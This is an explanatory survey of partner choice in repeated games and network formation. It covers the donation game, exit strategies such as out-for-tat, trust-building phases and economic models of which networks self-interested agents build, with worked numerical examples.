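# Partner choice in multi-agent games: how cutting and forming links shapes cooperation, inequality and network structure

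## Games, links and the choice to keep or cut them

Partner choice is an agent's ability to decide who it interacts with. An agent can be a person in a laboratory, an animal, a simulated player that follows a fixed rule, or a piece of software. In games with partner choice, agents decide how to treat their partners and whether to keep them. An agent may end a relationship after a bad experience and may start a new one, so who interacts with whom changes along with how agents behave.

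Biologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists study such games mainly because of an old puzzle: why anyone gives something up to help another person when they would be better off taking help and giving none. One answer is that when people deal with each other repeatedly, a cheated partner can cheat back. Another is that a cheated partner can leave, although a cheater can also leave to escape retaliation. Simulations in which players could walk away from a partner date from 1989. Researchers on networks took up the subject around 2000, experiments with human players who could change partners followed from 2011, and since 2024 the players have included language models, the programs behind chatbots. Older theory mostly took the structure of a population as given. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* notes that partner choice can be seen as an endogenous source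 of that structure, meaning that the structure comes out of the game itself.

### The donation game and its relatives

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, often in a simple form that game theorists call the donation game. To cooperate is to pay a cost c so that a partner gains b, with b greater than c. To defect is to pay nothing and give nothing. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, explain it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks: donating costs the donor something and helps the recipient more. Both choose at the same time. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent choosing a row earns:

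| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. In a single meeting, an agent therefore earns 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does. But two agents who reason this way earn 0 each, when they could have earned 2 each by both cooperating.

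In the donation game, the gap is the same in both columns (always c). Other prisoner's dilemmas can have unequal gaps, because they need only the ranking T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker's payoff" of a cooperator whose partner defects. The equal gap is convenient because total payoffs over many rounds then depend only on how often each player cooperates, not when, as *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* points out.

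Iyer and Killingback also analyse a large population in which individuals meet at random and the more profitable behaviour spreads. The share of cooperators, p, changes at a rate proportional to −c·p(1 − p). This is negative for any mixed population, so cooperators decline even if they start at 99 percent. The benefit b cancels out because, under random meeting, a defector is as likely as a cooperator to receive help. Cooperation can survive in this game only if more of the benefits go to those who produce them, and choosing partners is one way to achieve that.

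Two other two-by-two games have a milder conflict. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes one of them, the stag hunt, from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters each choose to hunt deer or hare. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, while hunting deer is worth 4 together and 0 alone, so deer is the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to join in. Both hunting deer and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, and the difficulty is trusting the other hunter to choose deer.

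In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Getting home is worth 3 to each driver, and clearing the road costs 1, which they split if both shovel. If one stays in the car, the other does best to shovel. With these payoffs, a randomly mixing population settles at 80 percent shovellers.

The ultimatum and dictator games are about dividing a sum of money. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth* reports mean offers of 40 to 50 percent in most experiments, and responders reject offers of 20 percent or less more than half the time. The dictator game removes the responder's veto, but dictators still give. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 64 percent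 of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3 percent of the money. In some network models, linked agents play these games. In *Social structure formation in a network of agents* (2019), for example, simulated agents play a hybrid of the two.

### Six agents and five links

A network is a set of agents and the links between pairs of them. Network scientists tend to call the agents "nodes" and the links "edges" or "ties". For example, a network might have six agents, A to F. A, B and C are all linked to one another and form a triangle. D is linked only to C, and E and F are linked only to each other.

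An agent's degree, k, is the number of links it has. Here C has degree 3, A and B have degree 2, and D, E and F have degree 1. A component is a set of agents linked to one another, directly or through others, and to nobody outside the set. The network has two components, one containing A, B, C and D and the other containing E and F. A chain is a component in the form of a line, where no agent has more than two links. E and F form the shortest possible chain. The larger component is not a chain because C has three links, but it would become the chain A–B–C–D if A and C cut their link.

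Clustering measures how often an agent's partners are also partners of each other. A's two partners, B and C, are linked, so A's clustering is 1. C has three partners, which make three pairs, and only A and B are linked, so C's clustering is 1/3. If E and F dropped each other and linked to the triangle instead, E to A and F to B, the result would be a core-periphery network, with the triangle as the well-connected core and three agents each attached to it by one link.

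Now suppose A, B and C cooperate and D, E and F defect. Cooperators have seven link ends, and six of them (86 percent) lead to another cooperator. If A met one of the other five agents at random, the chance of meeting a cooperator would be only 40 percent. When cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, this is called assortment. Defectors have three link ends, one of which leads to a cooperator. Cooperators therefore earn 3 × 6/7 − 1, or about 1.57, per link, and defectors earn 3 × 1/3 = 1. Let q be the chance that a partner cooperates. Cooperators earn more per link than defectors whenever b(q for cooperators − q for defectors) is greater than c. Random mixing in a large population makes the two values of q equal, so the left side is zero and defection wins, as in the result above.

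A and B earn a total of 4 points each from their links, C and D earn 3 each, and E and F earn nothing. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when all are equal, towards 1, when one agent has everything. CORE Econ's *The rules of the game* defines it as half the average difference between every pair of individuals, divided by the mean. The fifteen pairs here differ by 2.13 points on average and the mean is 2.33, so the Gini is 0.46.

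When comparing studies, it matters which Gini formula they use and how many points agents start with. Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient* sets out the other common formula, which uses the Lorenz curve. This curve plots the share of total income earned by the poorest x% of the population, for x from 0 to 100. The Gini is the area between the curve and the straight line of perfect equality, divided by the total area under that line. The two formulas nearly agree in large populations, but for n agents the Lorenz formula gives (n − 1)/n times the value of the first, which here means 0.38 instead of 0.46. Starting points have a much larger effect. Giving all six agents 10 points before they play leaves the gaps in points unchanged but lowers the Gini to 0.09. The coefficient also stops making sense when totals fall below zero, which can easily happen to a cooperator among defectors.

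### One round on a line of four

The network in that example was fixed. *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (Berner, Gross and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes networks whose links change on a prescribed schedule from adaptive networks, whose links change in response to what the nodes do. Partner choice produces adaptive networks because players' links affect their payoffs, which in turn affect their decisions, including those about links.

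Put four agents in a line, W–X–Y–Z, with b = 3 and c = 1. W, X and Z cooperate and Y defects. Each takes one action towards all its neighbours, as in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, and holding a link costs nothing. Payoffs here are sums over links, the usual assumption, although that particular model averages them over neighbours. (The choice is not innocent: a sum favours agents with many links.)

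They play. Y collects 3 from each side. X gains 2 from W and loses 1 to Y. The agents then see their results, and X, whose link to Y is a pure loss, cuts it. Last comes the forming of links. Suppose the rule replaces each cut link by drawing at random two agents who have no link, other than the pair that has just parted, and joining them if both agree. If everyone then repeats the same action, the next payoffs are:

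| Agent | First round | X cuts Y, no new link | Cut, then W and Z join | Cut, then W and Y join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (cooperates) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| X (cooperates) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Y (defects) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Z (cooperates) | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The cut alone changes the payoffs of only the two agents it separates. Once the freed link forms between W and Z, all four payoffs have changed, and the largest gains, 2 points each, go to W and Z, neither of which cut a link. The network is still a line, X–W–Z–Y, but the defector, Y, has moved from the middle to the end. In the last column, the draw links Y to W instead. Y immediately has a new cooperator to exploit and its payoff returns to 6, while W is worse off because of X's decision.

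Instead of cutting the link, X could have punished Y by defecting in the next round, which would also have taken 3 points from Y. But X's single action applies to every neighbour, so W would have dropped from 2 to −1 through no fault of its own, whereas a cut affects only its target. Defecting would have earned X 3 that round, compared with 2 for cutting, but W might then have cut X. Gross and Blasius (2007), in *Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks*, call the loss of links "topological punishment", because a defector depends on its neighbours for its payoff and has fewer of them as they cut or move their links.

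### What every model has to decide

The example round above used several rules, and changing any of them can reverse a result. Some rules also build in the result they are meant to explain. In *Coevolutionary games*, a review of models in which behaviour and links evolve together, Perc and Szolnoki (2009) warn that if cooperators seek out only cooperators while defectors may link only with defectors, the spread of cooperation is no surprise. They advise assuming that defectors are just as skilful at picking partners. The rules a modeller has to choose are listed below.

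- Who may cut? X acted alone. In Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, too, either partner may leave after any round. Some models on networks instead settle a disputed cut by a lottery that favours the higher earner. If a cut needed the consent of both, Y would simply refuse, since a defector never loses by keeping a free link.
- Who may form a link? If both sides must agree, agents with a bad record can find every door shut. If one side is enough, defectors can attach themselves to whomever they like.
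- What do agents know about strangers? In the model of Graser and colleagues, nothing, which isolates the effect of leaving from the effect of reputation. Perc and Szolnoki describe a model at the other end, where agents look for well-reputed partners among their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours. Cooperation did significantly better there than when agents drew new partners at random from everybody.
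- How often do links change, compared with how often agents change their behaviour? If links hardly ever change, the network is in effect a fixed one. Perc and Szolnoki review several models in which this ratio decides whether cooperators or defectors take over.
- Where does a new partner come from? "At random" can mean at random from the whole population or from those currently without a partner, and the two differ a great deal. Graser and colleagues re-match agents from a pool that holds everyone whose pair has just broken up, including agents who left and agents whose partners left them. Where cooperators tend to stay together, defectors crowd the pool, and a cooperator who leaves should expect worse company than the population average. The success of out-for-tat, the rule of staying only if both cooperated, turns largely on this.
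- What does a link cost? In the line of four it was free. Many models charge a link cost, κ, for holding a link whatever happens on it. That is a different thing from c, which an agent pays only when it helps, and from a living cost, λ, due each round even from an agent with no links at all. Some papers write c for all three.

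## The first models of leaving a partner, from 1989

In the 1980s, the standard explanation of cooperation among self-interested players assumed that they could not leave each other. Two players meet repeatedly without knowing when the game will end, so each can punish the other's defection in a later round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this account famous with two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their best-known entry was Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

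Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, restates an earlier theorem on when this works. Against a Tit for Tat player, no strategy does better than Tit for Tat, provided that the chance of a further round is at least (T − R)/(T − P) and at least (T − R)/(R − S). For b = 3 and c = 1, both fractions are 1/3. A permanent defector gets 3 from a Tit for Tat player in the first round and nothing after that. A cooperator gets 2 a round, and if the chance of a further round is 1/3, the game lasts 1.5 rounds on average, so the cooperator also gets 3. If the chance is higher, cooperating earns more.

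All of this depends on the defector still being there in the second round. If players can leave, a defector can take 3 from one partner, walk away before any retaliation, and take 3 from the next. This hit-and-run problem suggests that free exit should destroy cooperation. But according to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Gordon Tullock argued in 1985 that when people can leave an exploiter and look for someone better, everyone has a reason not to defect and to advertise that they cooperate.

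### Simulations with a way out

Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, studied a strategy contest in which players could exit after every game. Strategies had no memory, players had no reputations, and nobody could identify or trace a defector. Schuessler meant this to represent a large, anonymous society held together by voluntary exchange. Cooperation among egoists could still emerge, and it was much more robust than most game theorists and sociologists had realised.

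Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, ran a similar contest to test whether it can be rational to be moral. Their "moral program" never defects and exits if its partner defects. It did well against a variety of other programs, including Tit for Tat. Congleton and Vanberg (2001), in *Help, harm or avoid?*, extended the tournaments to three-person games with exit.

*Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation* (EdK-Group, 2000) reported a larger test. Some strategies stayed with defectors and tried to reform them, some left quickly, and some were opportunists that tried to profit from how the search for partners was likely to go. According to Axelrod, there were fifteen strategies, and from time to time the least successful tenth of the players swapped theirs for another drawn at random. The opportunists often did fairly well, but in most settings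 the best strategy was to cooperate and leave at the first defection. This strategy is called out-for-tat, a name Hayashi used in the title of a 1993 article, and learning programs have since learned it without being given it.

Out-for-tat is as unforgiving as Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its partner's first defection and then defects forever. In Axelrod's tournaments, Grim Trigger came 7th of 14 entries and then 52nd of 62, the worst result of any entry that was never the first to defect. But a Grim Trigger player punishes a defector by staying and defecting, and earns next to nothing for as long as the relationship lasts, while an Out-for-tat player leaves and can look for another partner.

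Axelrod had two reservations about the fifteen-strategy contest. Only the bottom tenth had to change, so a strategy that always scored slightly below average could survive, though it would die out if strategies reproduced in proportion to their success. The list of strategies was also somewhat arbitrary. Axelrod thought it better to let strategies evolve by mutation and selection, but Graser and colleagues did not run the large comparison described below until a quarter of a century later.

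### What a cooperator gains by leaving

Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that cooperators make up 30 percent of those seeking a partner. A hit-and-run defector meets someone new every round and earns 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average. A cooperator using out-for-tat has a 70 percent chance of meeting a defector, which costs it 1 and sends it back to searching. On average this happens 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times before it meets another cooperator, and from then on it earns 2 a round. After n rounds, a cooperator with this average luck has 2(n − 2.33) − 2.33 = 2n − 7 points and the defector has 0.9n. The cooperator overtakes after 7/1.1, or about 6.4 rounds, and by round 20 it leads by 33 points to 18. (Averaging over lucky and unlucky cooperators puts the crossing slightly earlier, in the sixth round, because some are still searching at that point and have not yet paid for all their failures.)

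The calculation assumes that cooperators remain 30 percent of the seekers, but their share falls as they pair off. Of 100 seekers, about 9 of the 30 cooperators meet another cooperator and drop out, which leaves 21 cooperators among 91 seekers, or 23 percent. The defectors' average earnings fall from 0.9 to 0.69, and to 0.56 a round later. Cooperators who are still searching also do worse, since they are more likely to lose a point in each new meeting.

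Cooperators return to the pool when a good partnership ends for an outside reason, such as a death or a move. Suppose this happens to one partnership in ten after each round, and that 61 percent of the population use out-for-tat while the rest defect and then leave. Cooperators then settle at 30 percent of the pool, about half their share of the population. At any time, 81 percent of cooperators are playing with another cooperator, so cooperators earn 1.43 a round on average, while defectors earn 0.9. If everyone were paired at random every round, cooperators would earn 0.84 and defectors 1.84. Leaving therefore pairs cooperators with each other more often than chance would, even though players know nothing about a new partner beforehand.

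### Choice and refusal

In the EdK-Group's simulations, chance decided who a player met next. Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion's 1994 model, the iterated prisoner's dilemma with choice and refusal, gave players more control. Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock (1994), in *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran the model with 30 players and payoffs of 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. One generation lasts 150 rounds and works as follows.

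1. Every player keeps an estimate of what a game with each other player is worth. All estimates start at 3.
2. In each round, a player offers a game to whoever has its highest estimate, and breaks ties at random.
3. The other player refuses if its own estimate of the proposer is below 1.6. The proposer then gets 1, and refusing costs nothing.
4. If there is no refusal, the two play one game.
5. Each player replaces its estimate of the other with 0.7 × the old estimate + 0.3 × the payoff it has just received. A refused player does the same with its payoff of 1.
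6. A player whose estimates are all below 1.6 makes no offers and gets 1.6 for the round. The model's name for such a player is a wallflower.

After 150 rounds, the 20 players with the highest average payoffs survive, and their offspring, with some mutations, replace the other 10. All estimates return to 3.

These rules protect even a player who always cooperates. A partner's first defection lowers the player's estimate for that partner from 3 to 2.1, and a second lowers it to 1.47, so the player refuses a third game. Two defectors play each other four times before refusing, as their estimates fall to 2.4, 1.98, 1.69 and 1.48.

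Smucker and colleagues then drew a network for each generation, linking any two players who had played each other often by the standards of that population. About three quarters of the runs ended in full cooperation, with every player linked to every other. In the remaining runs, the network passed through a few recurring shapes.

| Shape | What the players do | Components | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
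| Full cooperation | All cooperate and pick partners at random | 1 | 29 |
| Latching | Most defect at first, then cooperate with one or a few regular partners | 3–12 | 1–2 |
| Raquel and the Bobs | Everyone settles on one or a few especially cooperative players | 1 | 1–4 |
| Disconnected stars | Several hubs each have their own set of partners | 1–8 | 1–3 |
| Connected centres | Cooperators all play one another, and each exploiter attaches itself to one of them | 1–2 | 3–5 |
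| Wallflowers | All defect until nobody tolerates anybody | 30 | 0 |

"Raquel and the Bobs" shows how an exploited player can outscore the players who exploit it. The Bobs defect in their first game with anyone and cooperate afterwards, so a first game between two Bobs lowers each one's estimate of the other to 2.4. Raquel is a mutant who cooperates from the start. A Bob earns 5 from its first game with Raquel, which raises its estimate of Raquel to 3.6, higher than its estimate of anyone else, so it keeps choosing Raquel and cooperates from then on. Raquel loses its first game with each of the 29 Bobs but then has a cooperative game with each of them in almost every round, and averages 2.99 per game against about 2.83 for a Bob. As Raquel's offspring multiply, the Bobs divide their games among them, and each Raquel has fewer cooperative games to make up for its 20 or more bad first ones.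 There are usually fewer than ten Raquels when their scores fall below the Bobs' and they die out.

In the "connected centres" shape, a core-periphery network, exploiters open with a defection, suffer one in return and then cooperate. They estimate a cooperator at 2.82 and another exploiter at 2.4, so each attaches itself to a cooperator. The cooperators never choose the exploiters, but their estimates do not fall far enough for them to refuse. The cooperators would all be better off in a population without exploiters. Within the mixed population, though, a cooperator scores higher the more exploiters attach to it, because the long run of mutual cooperation outweighs the first loss.

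Angus (2006), in *Cooperation Networks*, points out that the network in this model only records who played whom and does not affect who plays whom next. In Angus's own model, two players form a link if both signal that they want one. Players give up a round's payoff to signal, and the link makes them more likely to meet again. Cooperation lasted only where players could form such links and the links had a large enough effect on who met whom.

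Full cooperation did not last in the choice-and-refusal model either. While nobody defects, players never use the parts of their programs that deal with defectors, so mutations build up there until some players can no longer protect themselves and less cooperative players invade.

### Why new partners should not cooperate at once

An equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009), Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara proved that if partners are free to leave, there is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first round of each new partnership. Graser and colleagues explain why. When everyone cooperates, each player earns b − c a round, or 2 in the running example, but a single hit-and-run defector would meet only cooperators and earn 3 every round.

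Out-for-tat cooperates from the first round, so it cannot take over completely. In the example with one partnership in ten ending after each round, out-for-tat earns more than hit-and-run when between 9 and 91 percent of the population use it. Above 91 percent, the pool contains so many cooperators that defectors do better and their numbers grow again, so the population settles at about 91 percent out-for-tat. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo studied this kind of leaving from 2010 under the name "conditional dissociation", and argued in 2014 that it is sufficient for cooperation to emerge.

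To keep defectors out altogether, players have to make a new partnership worth less than an old one. They can do this by defecting for the first round or more, then cooperating, and leaving if the partner defects after that. With b = 3, c = 1 and partnerships that rarely end by accident, one opening round of defection is enough. A cheat who defects in both the first and second rounds and then leaves earns 3 every two rounds, or 1.5 a round, while partners who stay earn 2. If b were only 1.5, the cheat would earn 0.75 a round and partners who stay only 0.5. With two opening rounds of defection, both would earn 0.5, so players would need three for the cheat to earn less than partners who stay.

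Economists call these opening rounds of mutual defection the trust-building phase, and Graser and colleagues suggest that players build trust by staying together through it. Both players forgo the gains from cooperation during the phase. Honest players go through it once per partnership and have a long time to make up the loss, but cheats have to go through it again with a new partner every time they exploit one.

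Cooperation also requires longer partnerships when players can leave. With one opening round, it is an equilibrium only if a pair has at least a one-in-two chance of surviving each round. If players could not leave and punished cheats by defecting forever, a one-in-three chance would be enough.

### Lost discipline against gained assortment

The option to leave helps both cheats and cooperators, so it could raise or lower cooperation overall. Graser and colleagues measured its effect by simulating 100 players whose strategies evolve. Each strategy is a small machine with several internal states. In each state it cooperates, defects or leaves, and the partner's last action determines the next state. Mutations can eventually turn any machine into any other, so the researchers didn't have to choose a list of strategies in advance. The comparison runs had the same rules, except that no machine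 could leave.

Cooperation was at least as common with the option to leave as without it for every combination of benefit and partnership length, and 42 percent more common on average. That average covers benefits from 1 to 6 times the cost. It would be higher if the range stopped at 5 and lower if it went on to 7.

To find out why, they compared two strategies that both defect in the first round and then cooperate. If the partner defects after that, a "retaliator" stays and defects forever, and a "leaver" leaves. With b = 3 and an 80 percent chance that a pair survives each round, a population of either type earns an average of 1.6 a round. A lone player that always defects earns 0.48 a round among retaliators, because each one stays with it and defects after being exploited once. Among leavers it earns 1.33, because each one leaves after being exploited and the defector can then exploit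 a new partner. Leaving therefore punishes the defector less than retaliation does, although the defector still earns less than everyone else.

When defectors are more common, assortment starts to matter. Leavers stay with each other and abandon defectors, so the defectors mostly meet other defectors in the pool. Retaliators stay with whoever they have met, so they produce no assortment. If b is large enough and partnerships last long enough, the benefit of assortment outweighs the discipline lost by not retaliating, and leavers are harder for defectors to overrun than retaliators.

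The cooperative populations in these simulations collapse in much the same way as those of Smucker and colleagues. Naive players, who have lost the ability to punish, earn the same as everyone else while nobody defects, so their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors then invade. If mutations are so rare that naive players have either died out or taken over before the first defector appears, leavers and retaliators are equally vulnerable. Leaving has an advantage when mutations are frequent enough for all three types to be present at once. Assortment then makes it harder for defectors to win, and more of the naive players die out when defectors lose.

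Graser and colleagues proved that leavers do better than retaliators in direct competition unless defectors are so common that both lose to them. Their proof covers all values of b, all partnership lengths and longer trust-building phases.

The option to leave also shortens the periods when everyone defects. During these periods, a player who defects and then leaves earns the same as everyone else, so this behaviour can spread by chance. Once it has taken over, a new type can appear that defects once, stays, and cooperates if its partner has stayed too. Only two players of the new type can reach a second round together, so they can cooperate without any risk of exploitation. Cooperation can return this way however short partnerships are. If players cannot leave, it can return only when partnerships are long enough for reciprocity to be profitable.

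Players in this model never make mistakes, and everyone in the pool is equally likely to meet everyone else. Mistakes could matter a lot, because a player who leaves at the first defection will also leave a good partner who defects by mistake.

### Restarts

A state can be an equilibrium even if a population is unlikely ever to reach it. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, worked out where populations end up in a simplified version of the problem. Each player follows a fixed sequence of actions and repeats the last one indefinitely. If the two players' actions ever differ, both go back to the start of their sequences. Players never change partner, but a cheat has to go through the opening rounds again, as it would with someone new. More successful sequences spread through an infinitely large population.

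Every stable sequence other than pure defection also begins with defection. The minimum number of opening defections is (T − R)/(R − P), rounded down, plus one. This gives one for b = 3 and c = 1, and three for b = 1.5, as in the calculation above. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gives two.

Pure defection is less likely to take over when sequences are longer. With those payoffs, very patient players and sequences of three actions, it takes over from a third of all possible starting mixtures. With seven actions, that share is at most one in eleven, and it shrinks towards zero as sequences get longer. But populations tend to settle on more opening defections than they need. The stable sequence with the fewest opening defections earns the most if everyone uses it, but many other stable sequences defect on it at some point, so it rarely takes over when sequences are long.

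Russell and colleagues also let pairs restart by accident, even when their actions match. Pure defection's share is then no longer guaranteed to shrink to zero, and cooperation can be stable only if the chance of an accident in each round is below (R − P)/(T − P). For b = 3 and c = 1 the limit is 2/3, so a pair needs a better than one-in-three chance of getting through each round. Axelrod's theorem gives the same limit for partners who cannot leave. But when the chance of an accident is close to the limit, the opening defections have to last so long that few pairs reach cooperation.

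## What a link costs and which networks form, from 1996

In the simulations of the last section, agents left partners who defected. Economists instead began by leaving behaviour out. They gave every link a benefit and a cost, and asked which networks self-interested agents would build. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, uses the job market as an example. More than half of the residents surveyed in one Massachusetts town had found their jobs through people they knew, so who knows whom affects who gets which job.

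The cost in these models is the link cost, κ, which gives agents a reason to hold few links. A living cost can have the opposite effect.

### Stability and efficiency

Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, assumed that two agents must both agree to form a link but that either can cut it alone. They called a network pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

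- no agent would gain by cutting one of its links;
- no two unlinked agents could add a link that makes one of them better off and the other no worse off.

The line W–X–Y–Z from the opening section fails the cutting condition because X earns 1 with its link to the defector Y and 2 without it.

A network is efficient if no other network gives a higher total payoff. An efficient network can still leave one agent worse off than it would be alone.

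Pairwise stability is a weak test. It assumes that agents consider one link at a time, do not look ahead, and cannot act in groups of three or more. A network that fails the test is unlikely to last, but one that passes may still change if any of these assumptions is false.

### The connections model

In Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model, contacts pass on information. An agent gets δ from each direct partner, δ² from each agent two links away, and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. It pays κ for each of its own links.

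With five agents and δ = 0.5, each agent in the complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else, earns 4 × (0.5 − κ), for a total of 10 − 20κ. In a star, one central agent is linked to the other four, who have no links among themselves. The centre also earns 4 × (0.5 − κ). Each outer agent gets 0.5 from the centre and 0.25 from each of the other three, minus κ for its one link, so it earns 1.25 − κ. The star's total is 7 − 8κ, which overtakes the complete network's at κ = 0.25 and falls to zero at κ = 0.875. Jackson and Wolinsky proved that no other network has a higher total between those two values.

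| Link cost κ | Efficient network | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete | Complete |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Star | Star, ring of five and some others |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | Star | Ring of five, empty network |
| 0.5625 to 0.875 | Star | Empty network |
| Above 0.875 | Empty | Empty network |

When κ is between 0.5 and 0.875, the star is efficient, but its centre gains by cutting links. Each link gives the centre access to only one agent, worth 0.5, while it gives the outer agent access to the centre and, through it, three others. At κ = 0.6, the centre earns −0.4 and each outer agent earns 0.65. If the centre cuts a link, it gains 0.1, but the dropped agent loses 0.65 and the remaining three lose 0.25 each, a total of 1.4. The centre has the same reason to cut its other links, so the network ends up empty.

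An agent will keep a link that costs more than 0.5 only if the link also leads to a third agent. So in any non-empty network that is stable at such a cost, every linked agent has at least two links. The only such network here is the ring of five. At κ = 0.55, each agent in the ring earns 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4. An agent that cut a link would become the end of a line and earn 0.39. The ring's total is 2, less than the star's 2.6, but no agent wants to change it.

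Agents who start without links would never form the ring. *Strategic Network Formation and Network Allocation Rules* (Rusinowska, 2014) describes Watts's 2001 version of the model, in which agents build the network one link at a time. If κ is above δ, the process ends at the empty network, even where everybody would prefer some other network. For costs between δ − δ² and δ, where the star is stable, a star forms only with some probability, which falls towards zero as the number of agents grows. At these costs an unlinked agent accepts a link with whomever it meets, so a star is unlikely unless nearly every unlinked agent meets the centre first.

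Jackson and Wolinsky let the end agents in a line of three pay the middle one to stay, and found that these payments can make the line unstable. If the agents bargain as equals, each end agent pays the middle one δ²/3. For δ = 0.5, this payment is 0.083, and when κ is between 0.25 and 0.33 the two ends do better to link with each other and stop paying, although the line has the higher total payoff.

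No pairwise stable network in this model has two separate groups of linked agents. Suppose one did. Each agent in either group has a partner who finds their link worth its cost. An agent from the other group who linked to that same agent would get everything the partner gets from the link, plus access to the partner. Two agents from different groups would therefore both gain by linking, so the network would not be stable.

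### The co-author model

In the connections model, a new link benefits third parties or leaves them unaffected, whereas in Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model it harms the existing partners of the two researchers who form it. Each researcher has one unit of time and divides it equally among joint projects. A project between a researcher with k links and one with m links is worth 1/k + 1/m + 1/(km) to each of them. The model has no explicit link cost, but each new project takes time away from the old ones.

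With four researchers, the efficient network is two separate pairs. Each project then has both authors' full attention and is worth 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to each. The pairs are not stable, however. Starting from the pairs A–B and C–D, the four can add links one by one, and at each step the two who link gain by it:

| Step | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, A–B and C–D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
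| B and C link | 2 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2 | 10.5 |
| A and D link | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| B and D link | 2 | 2.78 | 2 | 2.78 | 9.56 |
| A and C link | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 9.33 |

B takes on a second project because it gains 0.25, ignoring the 1 that A loses. By the last step, everyone is worse off than at the start. No agent can fix this alone, because cutting a link in the complete network lowers its payoff from 2.33 to 2.

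Jackson and Wolinsky proved that every pairwise stable network in this model consists of fully linked groups, with the larger groups much larger than the smaller ones. For example, six researchers could settle into a group of four and a pair. A member of the pair who linked with someone in the group of four would get 2.875 instead of 3, because the new co-author would have four projects.

Jackson and Wolinsky showed that no rule for sharing the proceeds can always make the efficient network stable if the rule treats agents in the same position equally and shares a group's product only among its members. Suppose any two linked agents produce 1 between them, three in a line produce 1.1, and three in a triangle produce 1. The line is efficient. Its middle agent must get at least 0.5, or it would cut one link and take half of the remaining pair's 1. That leaves at most 0.3 for each end. The ends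 would each get a third of 1 in a triangle, so they link, and the total falls to 1. Splitting the whole population's product equally among everyone, linked or not, removes the conflict between stability and efficiency, but it gives a full share to agents who produce nothing.

### Links that need no consent

Some links can be formed by one party alone, as when someone reads a web page or a working paper. Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Self-Organization in Communication Networks*, modelled agents who each hold a piece of information worth V to anyone who gets it. An agent who pays κ to link to another gets that agent's information and everything that reaches that agent through its own links, with no loss along the way. The other agent gets nothing from the link and cannot refuse it.

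The efficient network is a ring in which each agent pays for one link, to the next agent. With five agents, V = 1 and κ = 0.6, everyone gets all five pieces of information and earns 5 − 0.6 = 4.4. Many other networks are also equilibria, more than 20,000 with six agents. Bala and Goyal therefore simulated and analysed a process in which agents from time to time choose their best links given everyone else's current links, breaking ties at random. If V is greater than κ, the process always ends at the ring. In simulations with seven agents, who can form about four trillion different networks, it reached a ring in under 40 periods on average.

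When κ is greater than V, the process ends at either the ring or the empty network, depending partly on where it starts. With V = 1 and κ = 3, an agent in a ring of five keeps its link because it costs 3 and brings four pieces of information. In the empty network, a link would bring only one piece at the same cost, so no agent forms one.

These agents pay only for links they start themselves. Larrosa and Tohmé (2026), in *Formation of Circular Directed Networks with Shared Link Costs*, assumed instead that an agent pays a fee for every link along the paths that bring it information. In a ring of five, each agent then pays for four links instead of one. If each piece of information is worth more than one fee, the ring is still the only network in which every agent would lose by changing its links.

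### Which convention wins

In all of these models, one partner is as good as another. *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (Watts and Jackson, 2001) reintroduces behaviour by having agents choose an action as well as links. Each agent uses the same action with all its partners. In each period, one random pair reconsiders its link and one random agent reconsiders its action, each looking only at how everyone behaves now. Occasionally, an agent does the opposite of what it intended by mistake. Watts and Jackson worked out which networks and actions such a population has most of the time when mistakes are very rare.

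The stag hunt from the opening section shows the effect if each agent plays it with every partner (3 for hunting hare, and 4 for hunting deer if the partner does too, otherwise 0). When ten agents are on a complete network that they cannot change, three mistaken hare hunters are enough to make a population of deer hunters switch to hare, while switching back takes seven mistaken deer hunters. A population that starts out hunting deer will eventually switch to hare and then hunt hare almost all the time.

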